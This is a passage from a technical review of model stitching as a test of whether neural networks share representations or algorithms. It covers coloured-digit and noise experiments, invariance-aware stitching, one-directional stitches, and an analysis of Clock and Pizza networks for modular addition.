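These results are striking, but they don't compare the stitched model with the intact receiver on the same task, as a stitching penalty does. The birdsong network classifies only 6.59% of photographs correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing, so almost any stitch would have a negative penalty. Smith and colleagues recognised this problem and chose a harder standard, the receiver's accuracy on its own task, but this means comparing scores on two different tests. For example, the 100% accuracy on colour patches is higher than the 99.0% on handwritten digits partly because colour patches are easier.

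The birdsong result is also weak because the stitched model meets the harder standard only at the last cut, just before the receiver's final linear layer, where a linear stitch gives no information about the receiver. The 88.40% measures only how well a linear classifier can separate ten kinds of photograph using ImageNet features. The noise experiment is more informative because it succeeds at cuts that leave several of the receiver's blocks in use.

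Researchers normally train a stitch on a task that both networks already do, so an experiment that gives the receiver a new task cannot show that the ordinary procedure misleads anyone. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these tests depart from Bansal and colleagues' setting, but the tests do serve their purpose of excluding leakage. If the receiver's late layers can classify colour patches and noise, a successful stitch does not require the sender to supply the cue that the receiver learned to use. Smith and colleagues say that the stitch and the receiver together act as "a complex but fixed probe". The case against step 3 still rests on the first coloured-digit experiment, with some support from the texture and shape networks. The changed-task experiments help to explain the first one's result.

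### Why separated clusters can be enough

Smith and colleagues think they could align such different representations largely because each was well clustered by class, whatever information had sorted the inputs. This fits the geometry of affine maps, which can generally send ten tight clusters to any ten targets, whether colour, shape or a random number generator produced the clusters. The targets can also be in any order, which explains the shifted labels.

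To test the explanation, Smith and colleagues stitched noise into a greyscale-digit network at the third cut and widened the clusters. The stitched model scored 99.7% at a radius of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0, while the intact network scored 98% on its own digits. Depending on the noise, the stitched model can therefore beat, match or fall short of the intact network. Since there is no sender, none of these results is evidence about one.

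They attribute the fall in accuracy to the clusters becoming less separable, but what matters is whether the stitch and the receiver together can tell the clusters apart. A ResNet-18 layer at that cut has 2,048 values for an image of this size. If the radius is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, as the published procedure suggests, then even at a radius of 1.0 a linear classifier that read all 2,048 values could separate the ten clusters almost perfectly. The stitch has less freedom because it applies the same map at every position in the grid, and the receiver's remaining layers had learned to process quite different patterns. Usable information about labels likewise depends on the model that has to extract it.

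Clustering is not always sufficient either. In the ImageNet experiment, the noise reached less than 5% accuracy at the first two cuts. Noise stitched into VGG19 networks trained on colour gave very uneven results. For one network, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitch's starting weights. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might help, and that a 1×1 stitch may be unable to build the spatial patterns that some layers need. The number of classes also matters, since two clusters of noise stitched into the ImageNet classifier with 100% accuracy after one pass through the data.

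They also use the noise result to dispute the popular explanation that stitches succeed because trained networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Random vectors contain no such model, so a stitch can succeed without convergence. They grant that convergence might still occur for other reasons. Showing it would take evidence other than a stitch.

### Two meanings of "the same information"

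These experiments are compatible with the information-theoretic results because the two concern different kinds of information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* links perfect stitches to both layers having the same information about the label, while Smith and colleagues conclude that stitched networks can represent very different information about the input.

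Let $C$ be the colour class of an image, $D$ its digit and $Y$ the label. On Correlated images, all three always agree. Suppose that the sender's layer $Z_{\text{send}}$ identifies the colour and the receiver's layer $Z_{\text{rec}}$ identifies the digit. With ten equally common classes, each layer has $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the label, and neither adds anything to the other:

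$$I(Z_{\text{rec}};Y \mid Z_{\text{send}}) = I(Z_{\text{send}};Y \mid Z_{\text{rec}}) = 0.$$

This is Almudévar and Ortega's definition of functional similarity. The theory predicts that stitches will work in both directions, and they do at the first cut.

Now show the same two layers images with random backgrounds. The colour and the digit are then independent, so the sender's layer still has 3.3 bits about the colour but none about the digit:

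$$I(Z_{\text{send}};C) = \log_2 10, \qquad I(Z_{\text{send}};D) = 0.$$

Only the images have changed, not the networks. Mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs, and in the Correlated images the colour identifies the digit.

For this reason, even the stricter notion of representational similarity, which requires the same information about the whole input, could miss the difference. If one layer held only the colour class and the other only the digit, each would determine the other on every Correlated image. Real layers also hold details such as the exact shade or the slant of the handwriting, which would lower the score. But two networks that both classify by shape might also differ in these details. So neither a low representational score nor a high functional score on Correlated images settles whether the networks use the same cues. Testing that requires images whose colour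 does not predict the digit.

Testing which cues two networks rely on is easy when the candidate cues are known. A researcher can give both intact networks a digit on the wrong background and check their outputs. With natural photographs, researchers often have no list of candidate cues, so they need another way to find inputs that reveal them.

### Testing whether two networks share invariances

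*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, by Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, accepts the criticism of Smith and colleagues and proposes such a method. It argues that the misleading stitches occur because the standard procedure ignores invariances. A layer is invariant to a change in the input if its activations stay the same. For example, an ideal colour network is invariant to replacing a 3 with an 8 on the same background, but an ideal shape network is not.

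The method requires both forward and backward compatibility. Forward compatibility, the usual requirement, means that a simple map must turn the sender's activations into something the receiver's late layers can use. Backward compatibility means that inputs that produce nearly the same activations in the sender must also produce nearly the same activations in the receiver.

The second requirement has a simple logical basis. There is a function $s$ with $s(A_{\le \ell}(x)) = B_{\le m}(x)$ for every input $x$ if and only if

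$$A_{\le \ell}(x) = A_{\le \ell}(x') \;\Rightarrow\; B_{\le m}(x) = B_{\le m}(x')$$

for every pair of inputs. If the sender gives two inputs the same activations, no stitch can give them different ones. Take a sender that holds only the parity of three bits and a receiver that holds their count. The sender treats 000 and 011 alike, but their counts are 0 and 2. The pair therefore fails the backward test, although it stitches perfectly.

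On three bits one can list all the inputs. The Correlated images are less helpful, because they never show the same colour with two different digits. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore construct the inputs they need. For each training image $x$, they start from random pixels and change them over 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce

$$\frac{\|A_{\le \ell}(x') - A_{\le \ell}(x)\|}{\|A_{\le \ell}(x)\|}.$$

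The result is an image $x'$ that the sender represents almost exactly as it represents $x$. Features that the sender ignores need not match between the two images.

They then train the stitch on the constructed images. One objective is functional latent alignment, from their earlier paper, which trains the stitch so that the stitched model's activations $\tilde{b}_l$ match the intact receiver's $b_l$ at every layer $l$ from the cut to the last layer before the output. Here they compare the activations on $x'$ instead of $x$. They match activations at several depths to preserve what the receiver's later layers need, which direct matching at the cut alone may lose. They leave out the output to stop the stitch from exploiting quirks of the decision boundary, as it can when trained on the task.

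To see how the constructed images test for shared cues, take a colour sender, a shape receiver and an image $x$ of a 3 on green. Its partner $x'$ is also green but need not contain a legible 3. Because the sender hardly distinguishes the two, the stitched model will respond to the real photograph much as it responds to $x'$, and training has fitted that response to the receiver's reaction to $x'$. In symbols,

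$$\tilde{b}_l(x) \approx \tilde{b}_l(x') \approx b_l(x').$$

This is close to the receiver's normal activation $b_l(x)$ only if the receiver also represents $x$ and $x'$ similarly. A network that relies on shape won't, so the stitched model gives different answers from the receiver on ordinary images. If the receiver also relied on colour, the stitch would learn the correct mapping from training on $x'$.

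Athanasiadis and colleagues score the result by how closely the stitched model's output probabilities $h(x)$ agree with the intact receiver's $g(x)$ on ordinary test images:

$$\frac{g(x)^{\top}h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^{\top}g(x),\, h(x)^{\top}h(x)\big)}.$$

Two fully confident networks score 1 if they predict the same class and 0 if they predict different ones. A stitched model that gives ten classes equal probability scores 0.1 against a fully confident receiver.

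### Results of the two-way test

A failed stitch is informative only if the constructed images are good enough. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked this by stitching a network to itself, giving one copy the original image and the other its constructed partner. Direct matching gave almost perfect agreement at the cut. On CIFAR-10, the images also kept most of their meaning for the later layers. But on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the original and constructed versions diverged noticeably in some early or middle layers.

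They tested a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and two vision transformers, with three different senders for each configuration. In ordinary stitching, agreement with the receiver stayed high even between networks trained to rely on different information. Direct matching often gave low agreement for such pairs at early cuts but high agreement again at deeper ones. This would be expected if the deeper activations cluster by class, and it means that direct matching, which helps with step 2, does not solve step 3. With the constructed images, agreement dropped more sharply for the pairs expected to differ.

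A second test added new cues while the stitch was being trained. In their earlier paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues had put a marker, four pixels square, on each image, so that the marker's pattern or position revealed the class. Neither network had seen such markers before. Stitches trained on the task learned to use them and lost accuracy on clean images. Functional latent alignment and direct matching kept working on clean images, but both exploited the marker's position when the sender was trained on ImageNet, the receiver was trained on CIFAR-10, and the cut was deep in the networks.

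This shows that the low penalty may depend on a cue that neither network relies on by itself. In the later paper, every ordinary objective was prone to this error. Training on constructed images greatly reduced it for objectives that use the receiver's own activations, but training on the correct labels remained vulnerable even with those images. Training on labels doesn't use the intact receiver's response to $x'$, so its loss doesn't reflect that the receiver treats $x'$ differently from $x$.

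The earlier paper also tests stitches trained on only some of the ten classes. A stitch that translates between two representations should still work on the classes left out of its training, whereas one that merely assigns clusters to answers should not. All methods did worse with fewer classes, but functional latent alignment held up best when the two networks had learned different tasks, and task-loss training overfitted more.

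The third set of networks differed in robustness, as some had trained partly on adversarially altered images. In the earlier paper, ordinary ResNet-18s classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack, while robust ones classified about 85% correctly and about 41% under attack. Ordinary stitching suggests that the two kinds are quite similar, but they agreed much less under the two-way test. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination on that test.

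These results support the method, but a low score is hard to interpret. The constructed images start as random pixels and may look like nothing in the training data. Two networks might both classify birds by plumage and still react differently to such images. In the ImageNet experiments, agreement under the two-way test mostly fell steadily with depth, so some of the disagreement may come from differences that any two networks would show on unfamiliar inputs. The higher scores for robust pairs also fit this explanation, because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small, odd changes in the pixels.

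The measured similarity also depends on the choice of objective. Functional latent alignment gave higher similarity in convolutional networks, while matching the receiver's output probabilities gave higher similarity in transformers. But when the larger transformer was stitched to itself, matching output probabilities failed to recover the obvious solution. Athanasiadis and colleagues wrote that they could not draw definitive conclusions about functional latent alignment without a ground truth for similarity, and the same applies to matching output probabilities. The coloured digits provide something close to a ground truth for cues, which is why Smith and colleagues recommend such controlled cases for testing comparison methods.

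### Would shared invariances establish a shared algorithm?

A high score on the two-way test is stronger evidence than a low stitching penalty. It suggests that the receiver's layer does not depend on features that the sender's layer discards, even on inputs far from the training data. One would have to run the test in both directions to show that neither layer discards anything the other keeps.

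Even then, step 3 would not quite follow. The early layers of a colour network may carry the digit's shape even though the network's answers never depend on shape. Such a layer is not invariant to changes of shape, so it could pass the test with a shape network as receiver. Invariances at the cut show which features a layer distinguishes, but not which of them the network relies on. That depends on the sender's later layers, which the stitched model does not include.

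The summary of the method for general readers describes it as revealing differences in the "strategies" that networks use. That is reasonable if a strategy means a choice of cues, but the test does not show whether two networks use the same algorithm. Suppose that the middle layers of two parity networks both hold the one-hot count, $u = x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $x_3$. The first network's late layers read only the count, and the second's read only $u$ and $x_3$. The two middle layers are identical, so they share every invariance, and a stitch that copies the activations across satisfies functional latent alignment perfectly in both directions because the receiver gets its normal input. But one network finds the parity by counting and the other by a running exclusive-or. Changing the count while leaving $u$ and $x_3$ alone would change the first network's answer but not the second's.

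## One-directional stitches and the claim that better representations plug in

Stitching network A into network B and stitching B into A are separate experiments. The first joins A's early layers to B's late layers, and the second joins B's early layers to A's late layers, so the two hybrids share no frozen layers. Their baselines also differ, because the penalty is measured against the receiver, the network that supplies the late layers. A symmetric measure such as CKA gives one number for a pair of layers, whereas stitching gives two, which can differ.

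The simplest cause of disagreement between the two directions is a difference in accuracy. Suppose A classifies 80% of images correctly and B 90%, and each stitched model gives the same answers as its sender. Then stitching B into A produces a model ten points more accurate than A, while stitching A into B produces one ten points less accurate than B.

Equally accurate networks can also stitch in only one direction, because of the format of their activations. Take the parity network that counts the ones among three bits and the one that keeps a running exclusive-or. Write $c_1$ and $c_3$ for the entries of the one-hot count that stand for one and three ones. The affine stitch

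$$(c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3) \mapsto (u, x_3) = (c_1 + c_3,\; 0)$$

gives the second network the parity in place of $u$ and a zero in place of $x_3$. Its late layers compute the exclusive-or of the two, which is the parity, so the hybrid is always right. In the opposite direction, no affine stitch gets more than six of the eight inputs right, although $u$ and $x_3$ determine the parity completely.

If stitches succeed in both directions, each layer contains the information the other network's late layers need to reach their usual accuracy, in a format that the stitch can convert. If only one direction succeeds, the result supports this conclusion for only one of the layers. The other layer may lack some of the needed information or hold it in a format that the stitch can't convert, or training may have missed a good stitch. If both directions fail, these three explanations are possible for each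 layer.

### More data, longer training and greater width

Bansal and colleagues used this asymmetry to compare the quality of representations. In their "Anna Karenina" view, stronger networks should learn "better versions of the same internal representations". If so, plugging a strong network's early layers into a weaker network should improve the weaker one. They tested this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

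| What varied | Senders | Receiver | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 | 10,000 | The 25,000-image sender improves the receiver |
| Training time | 40, 80 and 160 epochs | 80 epochs | Senders improve with training and stay compatible |
| Width | 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard | Networks of other widths | Wide senders improve narrow receivers, but not the reverse |

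They plot these results layer by layer but do not state the size of the gains in the text. They also describe the first experiment's receiver inconsistently. The main text gives it 10,000 training images, while the appendix, describing the same plot, gives 5,000 in one place and the full dataset in another. One of the smaller figures is probably right, because a receiver trained on all 50,000 images is unlikely to gain from a sender trained on half of them.

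At the first few layers, all the senders did about equally well, but in the middle of the network, performance fell quickly as the sender's training set shrank. Bansal and colleagues concluded that some layers need more data than others. To check this, they trained about half of a network's layers, those at its two ends, on 5,000 images, then froze them and trained the middle layers on the full dataset. The resulting network came within 2% of the original's accuracy according to the main text, or about 3% according to the appendix. This supports their conclusion about data, but not the claim that the features are the same, because the middle layers could adapt to the frozen ones.

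CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0. This shows only that their layers differ, while stitching also shows which layer works better in the receiving network.

Bansal and colleagues argue that this compatibility was not inevitable. A network trained on few images might have learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky, and one trained on many might have learned only complex ones, such as a furry ear. Stitching would then have failed because the weaker network could not decode the stronger one's features.

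But the receiver does not have to decode a furry ear, because the stitch transforms the features first. If the complex features separate cats from trucks, an affine map may be able to turn them into activations that the receiver classifies as cat and truck. With the coloured digits, for example, the colour network improved the shape network even though colour is not a better version of shape.

### Other reasons for an improvement

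A stronger sender may simply carry more information about the label in a form that is easy to read. At the deepest cut, the stitch can measure only this. In Bansal and colleagues' formal definition, the sequence of hybrids starts with the intact receiver and ends with the intact sender. If the sender is more accurate, the final hybrid's error must be lower than the receiver's, whatever features either network uses. Only the earlier cuts can provide evidence about compatibility.

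At those cuts, one could train a linear probe on each sender and check whether the probe's accuracy predicts the gain. Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching to probes because early layers are hard to read linearly, and the receiver's late layers act as a powerful nonlinear decoder. This is a good reason to stitch at early layers, but a nonlinear decoder also does better when it gets more information about the label. So the gain does not show that the features are of the same kind.

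The stronger sender may also have completed more of the task by the same depth, since more data or longer training could lead a network to separate the classes earlier. Late blocks stitch into early ones with almost no loss, so a sender that is a block or two ahead should do well in a receiver that is behind. Matching layers by probe accuracy instead of depth could distinguish this from an improvement in shared features. If the gain then disappeared, the sender's greater progress through the task would be the likelier explanation.

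Width is a further difficulty, because wide networks would tend to make better senders even if each of the narrow network's features were as good as theirs. The standard network has 64 channels in its first layers, the narrowest has 16, and the widest has 128. An affine stitch from 16 channels can reach only a 16-dimensional part of the wide receiver's 128-dimensional space at each position. A stitch in the opposite direction can pass on the 16 most useful combinations of the 128 channels.

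The training-time experiment appears to use snapshots of a single run. The 160-epoch version would then be the 80-epoch version trained further, which would make their compatibility less surprising. The learning rate also drops to a fifth of its initial value at about the 80th epoch, so the later snapshot benefits from both more training steps and smaller ones.

The stitch itself may also add performance. Bansal and colleagues trained it on "the train set of the task" but do not say how many images that included when the networks were trained on only some of them. If it included all 50,000, the stitch learned from five times as many labelled images as the receiver trained on 10,000. It has the capacity to learn from them, since an affine stitch has 262,656 weights and constants at a layer where a ResNet-18 has 512 channels.

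If all three senders had stitches trained on the same images, the stitch may have helped each one about equally, so the ranking of the senders is fairly trustworthy. The claim that a hybrid beats the intact receiver is less secure, because the intact receiver got no such help. A fair baseline would stitch the receiver to itself.

### Gains from stitching a network to itself

Smith and colleagues ran this control on their coloured digits. They stitched the Digit network, which relies on shape, to itself and trained the stitch on Correlated images, where colour also gives the answer. With the cut before the first group of residual blocks, average accuracy on Correlated images rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. Accuracy improved from every starting point, although in one case only from 98.5% to 98.6% at its worst cut. No other network was involved, so the penalty can be negative without a better sender.

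They take this as evidence against the belief that the usual stitch adds no capacity. Their VGG19 experiments suggest, more specifically, that the stitch helps mainly when its training images contain something the receiver has not learned to use, in this case the link between colour and digit. Accuracy stayed very close to the baseline when they trained the self-stitch on the receiver's own kind of images, but rose when they trained it on Correlated images. Additional labelled photographs might help a 10,000-image receiver in a similar way.

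Smith and colleagues also swapped senders and receivers. These are their average accuracies on Correlated images for the same early cut:

| Other network | Alone | As sender into the Digit network | As receiver from the Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Digit (self-stitch) | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

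The Colour-Only network improves the Digit network by 2.1 points, and the Digit network improves the Colour-Only network by 29.9 points. If an improvement (a negative penalty) meant that the sender had the better representation, each network's representation would be better than the other's. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching accuracy is unsuitable for comparing representation quality.

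At this cut, the contradiction is clear only for that pair. The Correlated network loses accuracy as a receiver, and the Colour network has no room to improve. Smith and colleagues report that both networks gain at some layers, but receivers that already score 99.9% or more cannot gain much. That one pair is still enough to refute the idea that the sign of the penalty ranks all representations on a single scale.

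A weaker reading still holds, in which each stitch compares the sender's layer with the receiver's own early layers, for that receiver and those images. The Colour-Only network does badly alone because its training images contained no digits, so a stitch trained on images with digits can improve its performance a lot. The self-stitch also accounts for 1.7 of the 2.1 points that the Digit network gains in the other direction.

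Whether the texture and shape networks stitch in only one direction depends on the choice of baseline. The ordinary network stitched successfully into the shape network at the deeper cuts. In the opposite direction, accuracy rose from 10.6% at the first cut to only 49.2% at the last, and Smith and colleagues count this as a failure because the intact receiver scores 76.1% on ordinary photographs. But they tested this hybrid on stylised images, on which the same receiver scores only 7.2%, so the stitch succeeded at every cut by the usual definition of the penalty.

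### Large pretrained networks with a self-stitch control

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the self-stitch as their standard baseline in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*. They stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text. Both are 24-layer transformers. The task was to classify satellite images from the fMoW dataset, and the stitch was a small two-layer network with a nonlinear step, which made it more powerful than an affine map.

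They compared training the stitch on the task alone with a two-stage method. The first stage fits the stitch so that the hybrid's final features match the receiver's, and the second trains it on the task. For reference, a linear classifier on the final features of the intact networks scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2.

| Layer of the cut | DINOv2 into SigLIP2, task only | SigLIP2 into DINOv2, task only | DINOv2 into SigLIP2, two-stage | SigLIP2 into DINOv2, two-stage |
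|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1% | 38.7% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 50.7% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| 14 | 62.3% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| 18 | 68.6% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 70.4% |
| 22 | 68.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

At layer 6, stitching appears to work in only one direction when the stitch is trained on the task alone. The DINOv2-into-SigLIP2 hybrid scores 14.1 points below its receiver, while the SigLIP2-into-DINOv2 hybrid beats its receiver by 4.0 points. With two-stage training, the hybrids beat their receivers by 6.3 and 7.1 points. The networks and the form of the stitch are the same under both training methods, so the asymmetry arose because task training alone failed to find a good stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2.

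Some of these gains come from adapting to satellite images, which the stitch can do by itself. Mai and colleagues therefore put the same stitch into each network alone, at the same layer, and trained it with the same loss and data. The hybrids of two networks consistently beat these self-stitches in both directions. So an improvement can reflect something about the sender, as Bansal and colleagues supposed. But improvement in both directions does not fit the idea that one network has better versions of the other's features. Mai and colleagues suggest that the two networks have complementary strengths.

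### Asymmetry as loss of information

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega explain one-way stitches theoretically. A stitch from a single layer's input to its output exists trivially, because the layer itself is the required map. They argue that a stitch in the reverse direction will probably fail, because most layers discard information and so have no inverse. They conclude that asymmetry is mathematically inevitable.

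The forward half of the argument is correct if the stitch can be any function. The reverse half is not, because a stitch doesn't have to recover the original input. Let $f$ be the layer and $h$ the rest of the network after it. For every output $z'$ that the layer can produce, let $g(z')$ be any one of the inputs that $f$ maps to $z'$. Then $f(g(z')) = z'$, and

$$h\big(f(g(z'))\big) = h(z').$$

The right-hand side is the intact network's answer, so the reverse stitch has zero penalty however much information the layer discards. The discarded details could not have affected the answer, since $h$ never received them. Between two different networks, information loss can cause a real asymmetry, because the sender may have discarded something the receiver's answers depend on.

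Affine stitches within one network tend to show the opposite asymmetry. Early blocks stitch poorly into late ones because the layers between them are usually nonlinear, and an affine stitch cannot copy what they do. Late blocks stitch well into early ones even though they have discarded more of the image. Usable information explains this better than the loss of Shannon information, since an affine map can often extract more from later layers.

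Almudévar and Ortega measured the asymmetry in their large comparison of image classifiers by training a stitch in each direction for every pair of layers. They scored each stitch by again dividing the hybrid's accuracy by the intact receiver's. The differences between the two directions' scores clustered around zero but had heavy tails, meaning that many pairs were nearly symmetric while others were highly asymmetric. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that the cluster around zero comes from neighbouring layers that are almost identical. They give no figure for the spread.

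Differences in depth between the paired layers may account for much of the tails. The comparison paired every selected layer of one network with every selected layer of the other, so ten layers from a ResNet-20 and thirteen from a MobileNetV3 gave 130 pairs. Most of these pairs join layers at different stages of processing. The pooled distribution therefore doesn't show how often stitching is asymmetric between layers at the same depth, the case relevant to the "more is better" experiments.

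A stitch can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, so Almudévar and Ortega propose taking the lower of the two scores, as they did for CIFAR-100. The lower score is a sensible test of whether two layers are interchangeable for a task, but it cannot rank them because it doesn't show which direction did better. It is also subject to the weaknesses of the two stitches. For the Colour-Only and Digit networks, the scores are 99.9/97.8, or 1.02, and 98.5/68.6, or 1.44. The lower score, 1.02, would count a network that has seen only plain colours as a full match for one that relies on shape.

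### Direction and algorithm

A one-way stitch can rank two layers by how much task information they offer, but only for the given receivers and family of stitches, and only if the baselines are fair and training has found good stitches. The ranking does not show whether the networks run the same algorithm, as four pairs of perfectly accurate parity networks demonstrate. In the third pair, both networks keep a running exclusive-or, but the first is one layer ahead, so at the cut it already holds the parity while the second still holds $u$ and $x_3$.

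| First network's layer | Second network's layer | First into second | Second into first | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot count | One-hot count in a different order | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| One-hot count | Parity from a lookup table | 100% | 100% | No |
| Parity from a running exclusive-or | $u$ and $x_3$ | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| One-hot count | $u$ and $x_3$ | 100% | 75% | No |

The last column compares the intermediate quantities and how they depend on each other, regardless of layer. Both patterns of success occur with and without a shared algorithm. In the third pair, stitching would succeed in both directions if the first network were cut one layer earlier, because both layers would then hold $u$ and $x_3$. Trying several depths can therefore remove an asymmetry caused only by when the networks compute each quantity. Success in both directions still wouldn't establish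 a shared algorithm, since the second pair succeeds both ways without one.

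## Networks known to use different algorithms

Step 4 of the inference is the claim that two networks run the same algorithm if one stitches into the other. The parity networks show that this claim can be false, but they are invented. Researchers have tried to work out in detail the procedures used by networks trained on addition modulo $p$. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and keep the remainder after division by $p$, so 5 + 4 is 2 when $p$ is 7.

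### Multiplying and averaging on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$. A transformer first turns each number into a vector, its embedding. It then combines the vectors through attention, a weighted sum over positions in which the weights normally depend on the input. In many of the trained networks, the embeddings lay on circles:

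$$E_a = (\cos wa,\; \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The frequency $k$ is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a procedure that adds the two angles, as on a clock face. It multiplies the coordinates of the embeddings:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb, \qquad \sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

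The network then gives every candidate answer $c$ a logit, or raw score, of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Clock.

They found that a network with constant attention, which cannot multiply its inputs in this way, does something else. It averages the embeddings:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

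For $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the numbers 1 and 2 have angles of about 51° and 103°. Their average points at 77° and has length 0.90. Doubling 77° gives 154°, the angle of 3. In general, the average has half the required angle. The factor in front can also be negative, which turns the vector around, so the answer determines a line through the centre but not a direction along it. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity. The network does so approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from its ReLU units (units that replace negative numbers with zero), because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

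$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Pizza algorithm, named after the slices into which the lines divide the disc. Its weakness is the factor that depends on $a-b$. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is near the centre and all the logits are small. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embeddings.

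### Measures that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues use two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logit for $c$, $Q_{abc}$, responds to small changes in the embeddings $E_a$ and $E_b$. It is the average cosine similarity between $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_a$ and $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_b$. An averaging network scores 1, because its logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings. In an ideal multiplying network, the two gradients differ in direction by the angle $w(a-b)$, so the cosine similarity averages to zero over all pairs $(a, b)$.

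Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among inputs with the same $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all inputs. A score near 0 means that $a-b$ largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |
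| Ordinary attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula also explained more of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits than the Clock formula did, about 99% compared with 75%. Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. The networks mostly scored as averaging when little dependence was allowed, and as multiplying when more was allowed. Some networks may average on some circles and multiply on others.

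However, these results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34.31% of the single-layer transformers that solved the task and between 6% and 12% of deeper transformers. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future work.

### A derivation for three cuts

The following results are exact calculations of what stitching would show for idealised versions of the two procedures, not experimental findings. They assume that both networks have one circle with the same frequency, $p$ is odd, the formulas above hold exactly, and the stitch is affine. The cuts fall after the embeddings, after attention, and just before the final linear readout.

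After the embeddings, both networks hold $E_a$ and $E_b$, so the identity map works in both directions. The networks differ only in later steps, which the stitched model takes from the receiver.

After attention, the averaging network holds $m = (E_a + E_b)/2$ and the multiplying network holds the angle of the sum, $z = (\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$. Consider all the pairs that have the same answer $c$. As $a$ runs from 0 to $p-1$, both $E_a$ and $E_{c-a}$ run through $p$ evenly spaced points on the circle, and these points average to zero. Therefore

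$$\mathbb{E}[\,m \mid a+b = c\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every answer } c.$$

In the multiplying network, only a linear readout follows $z$, so a stitch from $m$ produces logits that are affine in $m$. The average of these logits over inputs with the same correct answer does not depend on which answer it is. Since cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, the stitched model's expected loss cannot be lower than the loss of those average logits, which is at least $\log p$, the loss of a model that gives all $p$ answers equal probability. The best affine stitch therefore gives the answers equal probability whatever the sender's activations are.

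Accuracy can rise somewhat above guessing, but not far. The values of $m$ that produce a given answer form a convex region, and at most one such region contains the origin. For every other answer, the region can include inputs on only one side of the origin, so when $p = 59$ it includes at most 30 of the 59 inputs. Accuracy is therefore at most 52%, and the best stitch may do worse.

The opposite direction succeeds. The stitch

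$$s(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z + (1, 0)\big)$$

averages the embedding of $a+b$ with the embedding of 0, because $E_0 = (1,0)$. The averaging network then receives the state it would normally have for the problem $(a+b) + 0$, and it gets this problem right.

Before the readout, the two networks' states differ only by the positive factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which does not change which logit is highest. The identity map therefore works as a stitch in either direction, but a linear stitch at this cut gives no information about the receiver.

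| Cut | Averaging into multiplying | Multiplying into averaging |
|---|---|---|
| After the embeddings | 100% | 100% |
| After attention | At most 52% | 100% |
| Before the readout | 100% | 100% |

So stitching the two networks at either end succeeds in both directions, even though their algorithms differ. Requiring success in both directions at every cut would correctly rule out a shared algorithm for this pair.

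But the failure after attention doesn't show that the algorithms differ either. Suppose the averaging sender is replaced with a second multiplying network that carries $E_a$ and $E_b$ past this cut unchanged and multiplies them one layer later. Its activations also average to zero for every answer, so the same bounds on loss and accuracy apply. In the opposite direction, a stitch can supply it with $E_{a+b}$ and $E_0$. The entire row of the table therefore stays the same, even though both networks now run the Clock. The failure shows that the sender has not yet put the sum into a form that an affine map can read.

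### The same algorithm at different frequencies

Stitching at the embeddings can also fail when both networks run the same algorithm. Let $p = 7$, and let two multiplying networks differ only in frequency, with 1 for the sender and 2 for the receiver. The sender places the number 1 a seventh of the way around its circle. The receiver has 4 at that position, because $2 \times 4 = 8$, which is 1 modulo 7. Similarly, the sender's 2 lands on the receiver's 1. If the stitch is the identity, the receiver therefore computes 4 + 1 for the input 1 + 2 and outputs 5 instead of 3. The hybrid is right only when the sum is 0 modulo 7, which is true for 7 of the 49 pairs.

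Choosing another linear map does not help direct matching. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over a full set of residues, for example

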